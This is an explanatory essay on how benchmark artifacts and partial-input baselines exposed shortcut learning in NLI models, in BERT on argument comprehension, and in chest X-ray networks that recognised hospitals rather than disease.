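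Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets of three types. For the "elicited" datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. For the "judged" datasets, people labelled existing pairs. Researchers made the "recast" datasets by automatically converting material from other language tasks. The hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets, including SNLI, where the margin was 35 points. Elicitation evidently produced many artifacts, but four of the six datasets were not elicited, so artifacts had other sources too.

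### Who found it

A student project first showed that a model could do much better than chance on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. Potts, who is also one of SNLI's authors, credits Leonid Keselman with observing this in "an outstanding project for this course in 2016". The project, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference* by Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman, mainly tested whether models would do better if they also received information from the photographs. Simple models improved slightly and complex ones did not.

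Three groups then published the result between March and June 2018. Gururangan and colleagues were first, in March, 31 months after the release of SNLI and 11 months after that of MultiNLI. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, followed in April with a method modelled on statistical hypothesis testing, and Poliak and colleagues presented their paper in June. As with visual question answering, the correction came partly from people who had built the datasets. Samuel Bowman, the lead author of SNLI and a co-author of MultiNLI, also co-wrote the March paper.

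Gururangan and colleagues list several earlier warnings, starting with a 2014 finding, a year before SNLI, that negation and word overlap strongly predicted the labels in SICK. In 2016 Danqi Chen and colleagues described problems with CNN/Daily Mail, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on news articles, caused by the automatic tools used to annotate it.

The closest parallel was the Story Cloze task, in which a system picks the right ending for a short story. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, February 2017) showed that a simple classifier could distinguish endings written as part of a whole story, endings added to someone else's story and deliberately incoherent endings by their style alone, without seeing the rest of the story. People write differently when given different tasks, and writing a false caption is a different task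 from writing a true one. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith worked on both this paper and the one on SNLI.

### Cues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only test can find only the cues that are in the hypothesis. Bowman and colleagues had already noticed another kind of cue in 2015, the overlap in words between the two sentences. Given a caption about a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection, all their models predicted that "A man bit a dog" followed from it. The two sentences shared most of the relevant words, and the models failed to account for who was biting whom.

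*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set called HANS to test for this. It targets three rules of thumb that a model might learn. The first is that a premise entails any sentence made up of its words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The second is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The third is that a premise entails any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage these rules. The word-overlap rule gave the right answer on 2,158 of its training examples and the wrong answer on 261.

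McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then the state of the art. On HANS, all four were nearly always correct when the rules gave the right answer, but they mostly scored below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS items that swapped subject and object. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, so some of the sentences are tricky for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the rules were right or wrong, so their errors did not come from following the rules.

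The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI hardly changed. The models had been able to learn the difference, but the original training data had not required it. However, in one experiment, the added passive sentences were all examples in which the hypothesis did not follow. BERT then misclassified every passive example in which it did follow, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added examples.

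Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the general point with an invented dataset. They put one meaningless code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
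| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model given only the hypothesis or only the premise therefore does no better than chance, and the dataset appears sound. But a model given both can label every item correctly from the two code words, without understanding either sentence.

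Something similar occurs in SNLI, on a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items it had previously missed. One was the pair "camera" and "The young boy is crying". A person would not call this a contradiction, but children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, and workers writing false captions described them as crying. A low score from a partial-input baseline therefore rules out artifacts only in the part of the input that the model was given.

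### Whether the models ignored the premise

A high score can also mislead. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested how far such results apply to models that receive both sentences. They took SNLI items that simple models had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone or from a collection of words, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", for example, they moved the girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara.

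A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, switched to the correct new one in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% of cases when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses are the ones with the added purposes and details, so a model that had learned to treat these as signs of neutrality would make this mistake, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. RoBERTa did use the premise, but the cues or the unfamiliar edits lowered its average accuracy to about 73% across the 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test.

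Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models can often override the cues, and called partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), using a test that needs no hand editing. They replaced each premise with one from another item. Since two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Across ten datasets, some of which included pictures, they found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, became less attentive to the swapped part as the researchers put more worked examples in its prompt, although its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

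### Repairs and new artifacts

One proposed remedy was to keep the data and change how much each example counts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, estimated how predictable each label $y$ was from its hypothesis $h$, and gave the example a weight in training of

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

This gives a low weight to contradictions that start with "Nobody" and a high weight to entailments that do. With a smoothed version of these weights, DIIN trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, a judged dataset where MultiNLI's cues were misleading, but fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI. Developers who remove a shortcut can thus expect a lower score on the benchmark that rewarded it, which discourages them from removing it.

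Others collected new data. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues asked workers to write hypotheses that a strong model would label wrongly but other people would label correctly. After each of three rounds they trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers try to fool it. The resulting benchmark, ANLI, was much harder, and hypothesis-only models did worse on it than on SNLI or MultiNLI:

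| RoBERTa's accuracy (%) | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on old data and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on old data and ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 |

Chance here is 33%. The bottom row shows that the old giveaways didn't help on ANLI. But a hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI's own examples scored 10 to 16 points above chance, so the new workers had left new giveaways. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the test's difficulty, since the same model did well elsewhere. The small gain also means that the model could get most of its above-chance score in those rounds without the premise.

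Meanwhile, the best score on SNLI's Hard subset rose from 72.7% for DIIN to 84.7% for RoBERTa with ANLI in its training data. RoBERTa scored 84.5% without ANLI, so ANLI accounted for little of the improvement, most of which no doubt came from a better language model.

Replacing the workers with language models made the artifacts worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the generated data, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, usually to contradict a caption. In Mistral's data, 99% of the uses of "There" were in entailed hypotheses. The models may have copied the word from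 the example in the instructions, "There are animals outdoors", much as the workers seem to have picked up "animals" and "outdoors".

An ordinary quality check would not have revealed any of this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with GPT-4's labels on 94% of a sample of pairs, slightly more often than they agreed with SNLI's labels.

### Use since 2024

By then NLI was no longer a main test for new language models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's had reported an NLI score. They tested six Llama and Mistral models on five NLI benchmarks and argued that the benchmarks could still distinguish better models from worse ones. The best models scored 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI. These were base models, without the later training that turns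 a language model into an assistant, so their scores are a poor guide to what systems can do in 2026.

The newer models also had much less opportunity to learn the workers' habits, because they saw only a handful of examples in the prompt, whereas DIIN and BERT trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two models for overlaps with the test items and found that contamination had almost no effect on the scores. When they examined 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model had got "wrong", every one was open to interpretation. At that level of accuracy, the score partly measures agreement with the labels the original workers chose.

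The partial-input test has spread to newer benchmarks, including some that ask a model to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that rules based only on a step's position can do well on these benchmarks. In τ-bench, a set of tasks for agents, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. The rest were labelled by convention. Where few failures had a real decisive step, the labelled step was almost always the one at which the agent gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step was almost always right.

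*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether models acting as judges use such cues. It edits the record of an agent's attempt so that the cue moves but the error stays in place. Any change in the judge's answer must then come from the cue.

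## Argument comprehension: BERT and the word "not"

The artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI became widely known only after many teams had published high scores. For a related test of whether a system can follow an argument, a high score and an explanation of it appeared in the same paper. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT came within three points of untrained people. They argued that it did this by exploiting telltale words such as "not", and that the result should be discarded.

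### The task and the 2018 competition

Most arguments leave an assumption unstated. "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on its being bad to get wet, which hardly anyone would bother to add. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, researchers call this missing link a warrant. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, turned the idea into a multiple-choice test. A system receives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, and has to choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. One item in the test set is about Google:

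| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Warrant (correct) | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Alternative warrant (wrong) | All other search engines redirect to Google |

The alternative warrant has to connect the same reason to the opposite claim. If all other search engines redirect to Google, people can't really avoid it, which suggests that Google is a harmful monopoly.

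Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) describe in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* how they built the 1,970 items from readers' comments on 188 *New York Times* debates. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the alternative warrant first. Workers later created the correct warrant by changing the alternative as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence, so the correct warrant often contained a negation that the alternative lacked.

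The team used 1,210 items for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing, with the test items taken from the most recent debates. In a separate study, 173 people answered ten items each and averaged 79.8% correct. Those who already knew a lot about reasoning, logic and argumentation averaged 90.9%.

Twenty-one systems entered the 2018 competition. The winner, GIST, scored 71.2%, and the runner-up scored 60.6%. Only three systems did significantly better than a program that guessed, which would score 50% on average. GIST included a component trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and the organisers suggested that outside knowledge of this kind might be the key to the task.

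### What "77%" was

Niven and Kao trained the larger version of BERT on the task 20 times. Each run had a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. In five runs, training failed and BERT scored close to chance, a known problem when the training set is small.

| Test accuracy | % |
|---|---|
| BERT, best of 20 runs | 77.0 |
| BERT, mean of the 15 successful runs | 71.6 |
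| BERT, median of all 20 runs | 71.2 |
| BERT, mean of all 20 runs | 67.1 |
| GIST, mean | 71.1 |
| Untrained people, mean | 79.8 |

The three-point gap therefore compares BERT's best run with the average person. The median run scored 8.6 points below the average person and about the same as the 2018 winner. Picking the best of 20 test scores also favours lucky runs, and with 444 items the standard error of a single score is about two points.

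Even 71% seemed too high to Niven and Kao. Solving the Google item requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirection and consumer choice bear on monopoly, and they had not given BERT that knowledge. BERT had already trained on the English Wikipedia, so this was a weaker reason for suspicion than it sounds, but it led them to look at the items that were easy for BERT, where they noticed the telltale words.

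### Measuring a cue

They defined three quantities for a cue $k$, which could be a single word or a pair of adjacent words. If $A_k$ is the set of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue, its applicability is the number of items in that set:

$$\alpha_k = |A_k|$$

Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is the correct one. If $C_k$ is the set of items in $A_k$ for which this is true, then:

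$$\pi_k = \frac{|C_k|}{|A_k|}$$

Coverage is the share of all $n$ items in the dataset to which the cue applies:

$$\xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

With two warrants to choose from, a cue helps if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single word was "not". It appeared in exactly one of the warrants in 64% of all items, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those cases. The last column below gives the expected accuracy of a program that chooses the warrant with "not" where it can and guesses otherwise:

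| Items | Coverage of "not" (%) | Productivity of "not" (%) | Accuracy of the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 66 | 65 | 60 |
| Development | 44 | 62 | 55 |
| Test | 77 | 52 | 52 |
| All | 64 | 61 | 57 |

The news article *Has BERT Been Cheating?* (Synced, 2019) misreported the 61% figure as the accuracy that always choosing the warrant with "not" would give across the dataset. The figure excludes items where the rule doesn't apply. On the test set, where BERT scored 77%, the rule is hardly better than guessing.

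The word "not" therefore can't explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao describe it as one cue among many. Other words such as "is", "do" and "are" also helped, though less, and pairs such as "will not" were strong predictors of the correct answer. On the items that were easy for BERT, it relied on "not" less than two simpler models did. Niven and Kao took this as a sign that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations.

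### Removing the claim and the reason

The next test was a partial-input baseline, like the hypothesis-only models in natural language inference. Niven and Kao retrained BERT with the claim, the reason, or both removed. When both are removed, the input contains only the two warrants, so there is no argument to complete.

| BERT's input | Median accuracy (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
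| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |

Given only the warrants, BERT scored 71% in its best run, six points below the 77% it reached with the full argument. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Because these gains add up to the six-point gap, Niven and Kao concluded that spurious cues "entirely accounted for" BERT's performance.

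That sum is weak evidence. It uses the best runs from four separately trained sets of models, and the two gains might come from the same items, in which case they should not be added. The method also fails on the medians. Adding the reason lowered the median by 10 points and adding the claim lowered it by 17, so the same sum would predict a median of about 40% for the full input, but the actual median was 71%. Failed training runs probably pulled those two medians down.

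The warrant-only score is harder to dismiss. The best warrant-only run improved on the 50% chance level by 79% as much as the best full run did. But a model could do well on warrants alone without relying on accidents of wording. Other search engines really don't redirect to Google, so a model that preferred true statements would get this item right without following the argument.

### Adding mirror images

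The task's design made a better test possible because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim. Each item therefore has a mirror image, in which the claim is negated and the correct answer switches. In the mirror image of the Google item, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. The repaired dataset contains both the originals and their mirror images, so a word that favours the correct answer in an original favours the wrong one in its mirror image.

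A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant for an item and its mirror image, so it will be right on only one of them. If it gets 77% of the originals right, it gets 23% of the mirror images right and averages 50%. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the repaired set. Its best run scored 53.3% and its median was 50.5%.

This is much stronger evidence than the sum because it shows that BERT, after training on the original items, hardly took the claim into account. A system that gives the same answer whichever side is being argued has not understood the argument. The result doesn't show which cues BERT used instead, since a model that favored true statements would also fail on the mirror images.

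It also does not show that BERT could not have learned to use the claim. Niven and Kao report in a footnote that BERT scored above chance when they trained it on the negated items as well. They attribute this to further cues that combine words in the claim with words in the warrant, and leave the details to a later paper. Their conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is therefore well supported when BERT is trained on only the original 1,210 items, but less so when the negated items are added.

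### Earlier warnings

Niven and Kao had been suspicious for over a year. Their entry came fourth in the 2018 competition, and they described it that April in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12*. An improved version averaged 64.4% over 200 runs, and still averaged 60.6% without the claim. They wrote that the model was "not necessarily learning the intended task". They also noticed negation in about 70% of the training items, but examined only whether its position, in the first or second warrant, predicted the answer.

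In June 2018 the organisers, Habernal and colleagues, reported that the correct warrant contained a negation in all 32 test items that every system solved, while the wrong warrant contained it in the 13 items that no system solved. They traced the problem to how workers had written the warrants, and proposed doubling the test set by adding items with opposite claims and switched warrants, which Niven and Kao did a year later.

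The task's creators had tried something similar before the competition. According to Niven and Kao, the paper that introduced the task included an experiment in which the training set contained mirror images but the test set did not. The models' performance fell to chance, and the creators suggested that the items might have become too similar for their simple models to tell apart.

BERT's score and its correction were published together, so the correction time for that claim is zero. The report of the artifact was published ten months after the task. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* praised Niven and Kao for distrusting their own success instead of submitting another paper about a record score.

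### Use of the repaired dataset

The repair also changed the picture of the 2018 competition. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, rebuilt six of the systems and ran them on both versions:

| System (rank in 2018) | Original items (%) | Repaired set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GIST (1) | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| BLCU NLP (2) | 64.2 | 46.6 |
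| ECNU (3) | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| NLITrans (4) | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| SNU IDS (12) | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TakeLab (16) | 54.1 | 52.3 |

GIST lost its entire lead. The best system on the repaired set was NLITrans, Niven and Kao's own entry.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine language models that had never trained on the task and so could not have learned its cues. They combined the reason and claim with each warrant in turn, and counted the text to which a model assigned the higher probability as its answer. All nine did slightly better on the repaired set than on the original. The best, RoBERTa-large, scored 59.9%.

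Two years later, *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) reported that RoBERTa-large did far better after training on the repaired items, averaging 81.5% over five runs. When the researchers removed the claim from the input, the model scored exactly 50%, which the repaired set's design guarantees for any model that can't see the claim. Without the reason, it scored 78.5%, compared with 83.1% for the full input in the same test.

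Branco and colleagues took this as a strong sign of remaining shortcuts, which would fit Niven and Kao's footnote. They looked for individual words that could explain the score and found none strong enough. They also found no overlap between the test items and the models' original training text, so contamination was an unlikely explanation. But a model that scores well without seeing the reason isn't necessarily using a shortcut. Someone who reads only "Google is a harmful monopoly" can sensibly choose the warrant that all other search engines redirect to it. A model has to use the claim to do well on the repaired set, but it often doesn't need the reason.

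It also contains some strange arguments. One original item defends comment sections on the grounds that the writer looks forward to reading them. Its mirror image uses the same reason to argue that comment sections have failed, because they distract the writer from work. People might find such items harder than the originals, but the human score that Branco and colleagues use for comparison, 90.9%, comes from the original set.

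Niven and Kao wanted the repaired set to become the standard, but researchers still use the original. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) used the original to test a program that translates arguments into formal logic, and did not cite the repair. The program could derive the claim in 27.6% of cases without any warrant and in 29.2% with the correct one, so the correct warrant made little difference.

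*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, also included the original items. Henning Wachsmuth, who had helped create the argument comprehension task, also worked on *ArgBench*. The paper used the F1 score, which is close to accuracy when two answers are about equally common. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.8% and Qwen3-32B scored 87.6%. With no examples, they scored 86.5% and 85.0%.

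Niven and Kao's finding concerns BERT, a 2018 model, and provides little evidence about these newer models or the stronger ones available in late 2026. Llama and Qwen answered without being trained for the test on the 1,210 items, so they had little chance to learn BERT's cues, and choosing "not" would have scored only about 52%. Contamination is a more plausible worry, since the original items and their answers have been public since 2018. Testing the models on the repaired set would show whether they take the claim into account, but it would not rule out contamination, because the mirror images have been public since 2019.

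## Chest X-rays: models that recognised the hospital

Like the sentences that paid workers wrote for the language benchmarks, X-rays can contain giveaways, because their appearance depends on the machine, the technician and the hospital as well as on the patient's lungs. On 26 September 2017, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Seven weeks later, a team at Stanford University announced that a neural network trained on these images could detect pneumonia better than radiologists.

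### The claim and the first doubts

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, compared the network with four Stanford radiologists on 420 of the NIH X-rays. They had no definitive diagnoses for these patients, so they measured how well the readers agreed. They scored CheXNet against each radiologist in turn, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The measure was the F1 score:

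$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a reader's pneumonia cases that the reference reader also called pneumonia, and recall is the share of the reference reader's pneumonia cases that the reader caught. On the F1 score, which combines the two, CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The difference was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. The best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly higher than CheXNet.

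The radiologists also had to work without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. The paper listed these limitations, but the university's announcement, Kubota's *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (2017), omitted them.

The first public doubts concerned the labels. NIH had used a program to extract them from radiologists' written reports, and on 18 December 2017 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published a critique of them on his blog. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces some of his examples, a set of X-rays labelled as showing a partly collapsed lung, with red boxes around the wrong labels and orange boxes around the doubtful ones. According to HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now*, he also asked what "pneumonia" meant in this collection, since it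 could mean a pattern visible on the X-ray or a diagnosis a doctor had reached with the help of symptoms.

Oakden-Rayner later checked samples of the images by eye for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) and judged that only 50% to 60% of the pneumonia labels were right. About 80% of the X-rays labelled as showing a pneumothorax (air around the lung) also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model could score well by detecting the drain, but it would then miss untreated patients.

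Bad labels could have harmed CheXNet's training, but they do not explain its result against the radiologists, because the Stanford team collected new labels for the 420 images used in that comparison.

### Testing at other hospitals

CheXNet's training and test images all came from NIH. In July 2018, about eight months after the announcement, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, none of whom had worked on CheXNet, reported how a network of the same design performed at other hospitals, in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). A revised version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), appeared in *PLOS Medicine* that November.

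They used 158,323 X-rays: the 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and compared each network's AUC on new patients from the same source with its AUC elsewhere:

| Training data | AUC, same source | Outside source | AUC, outside source | Significant drop |
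|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | no |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | no |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | yes |

The AUC fell in all five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three. The other two involved Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop reliably. Some of the decline may have come from differences in labelling. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter.

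The network trained on both sources had by far the best score, 0.931, at ranking a mixture of patients from both. But when the researchers tested it on each source separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about the same as the networks trained on one source.

### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which technicians take to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. The looser labelling probably raised the rate further.

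| X-rays | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Suppose a model knows only which hospital an X-ray came from, and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher number than every NIH patient. To find its AUC, take a random pneumonia case and a random case without pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied 79.9% of the others. The model therefore gets the order right with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. Both X-rays come from the same hospital with probability 0.252, and the model then has a tie, which counts half:

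$$\text{AUC} = 0.731 + \frac{0.252}{2} = 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues added the same check after outside reviewers had read their analysis. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on their test set, which had a slightly different mix of patients. This was higher than either single-source network scored on patients from its own hospital, although the mixed test set made the task easier for the hospital-only ranking.

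The calculation can also account for the combined network's 0.931. Ties arise only between patients of the same hospital, where that network's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733. Of all pairs, 18.4% are from Mount Sinai and 6.8% from NIH. If the network broke the ties at those rates and otherwise always ranked Mount Sinai patients higher, it would score

$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 = 0.929$$

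The network scored almost exactly that. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and their pneumonia may have been easier to see, so the match does not prove that the network recognised the hospital. The hospital is also a legitimate clue to the risk of disease in this mix of patients, but a doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs help telling which patients there have pneumonia.

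### Changing the pneumonia rates

To find out whether the networks exploited the difference in rates, Zech and colleagues created it artificially. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, but they varied how the cases were divided between the sources. The hospital-only column below comes from the same calculation as before:

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai (%) | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two sources | Network's AUC, Indiana |
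|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two training sources had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on those sources. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on the training sources, whichever of them had more pneumonia. In Indiana, it scored lower than with equal rates. The size of that decline is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the rise on the training sources is large and clear. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease, because the researchers changed the rates while keeping the sources the same.

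### The metal token

Another network, trained to name the source of an X-ray, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. To see how it did this, the researchers made heatmaps. The network reduces each image to a 7-by-7 grid before it answers, and they calculated how strongly each square indicated NIH.

On some images, the heatmap highlighted a small metal token in the corner. Technicians place these tokens on patients to mark the left or right side of the body, and their appearance often differed between hospitals. The token became the study's best-known detail, but it was one of many clues. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Neighbouring squares draw on overlapping parts of the picture, so these were not 36 independent clues. Even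 so, covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital. Differences in image processing or file compression may also have revealed it.

The problem persists even when all the images come from one hospital. A network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers learned how it did this only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Recognising the department could help a model predict pneumonia, which was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

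### The evidence about CheXNet itself

Zech and colleagues trained their own version of CheXNet rather than testing the original, so their study does not prove that CheXNet had learned to read hospital tokens, as people sometimes claim. The heatmaps with the token came from the network trained to name the hospital. CheXNet could not have benefited from differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, because all of its images came from one hospital. The closest equivalent in the study was the network trained on NIH images alone. Its AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai and 0.025 in Indiana, much less than the combined network's did.

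A network trained on X-rays from a single hospital can still use clues other than signs of disease. In the 2018 essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning*, Zech published heatmaps from a network trained to find disease in NIH images. The network ranked one patient's pneumonia risk above 97.5% of the others, and the patient's right lung did show suspicious signs. But two of the most suspicious areas counted against pneumonia, and the image's lower edges contributed most in its favour. On other X-rays, the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers counted towards a prediction of disease. To detect an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, the network used the heart as well as the markings. These are selected examples, so they show that such clues affected some predictions but not how much the overall score depended on them.

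The claim about radiologists weakened for a different reason. Two weeks after the *PLOS Medicine* article, the same journal published the Stanford team's larger comparison, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). This time nine radiologists took part, and the majority vote of three chest specialists served as the correct answer. The new network, CheXNeXt, had an AUC of 0.851 for pneumonia, compared with 0.823 for the radiologists. The difference was not significant, and its confidence interval included a clear advantage for either side. Of the 14 conditions, the network was significantly better on one and the radiologists on three. All 420 test images again came from NIH, which the team listed as a limitation.

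### COVID-19: the same mistake on a larger scale

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, no hospital had a large public collection of X-rays from infected patients. Researchers gathered COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites, and often took their images of uninfected patients from ChestX-ray14 or similar collections. The source of an image could therefore predict its label perfectly, making it an even stronger clue to the diagnosis than the hospital had been in Zech's study.

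COVID-Net, one of the best-known systems, appeared in March 2020. In April, *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) showed that networks trained on such collections did about as well when the centre of every X-ray was blacked out, removing most of the lungs. This was a partial-input baseline, like the question-only models in visual question answering. Many similar papers still followed.

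*Was there COVID-19 back in 2012* (Gichoya, 2020) tested COVID-Net itself in June. COVID-Net classified 55.3% of images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and 23.4% of images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, as showing COVID-19. Both collections end in 2017 or earlier, so all these findings were false. Among recent patients from Emory Hospital, COVID-Net detected 61.4% of those who had tested positive, and about half of its positive results were wrong. No system could have detected every infected patient, because some have normal X-rays, but this doesn't explain the false positives on the older images.

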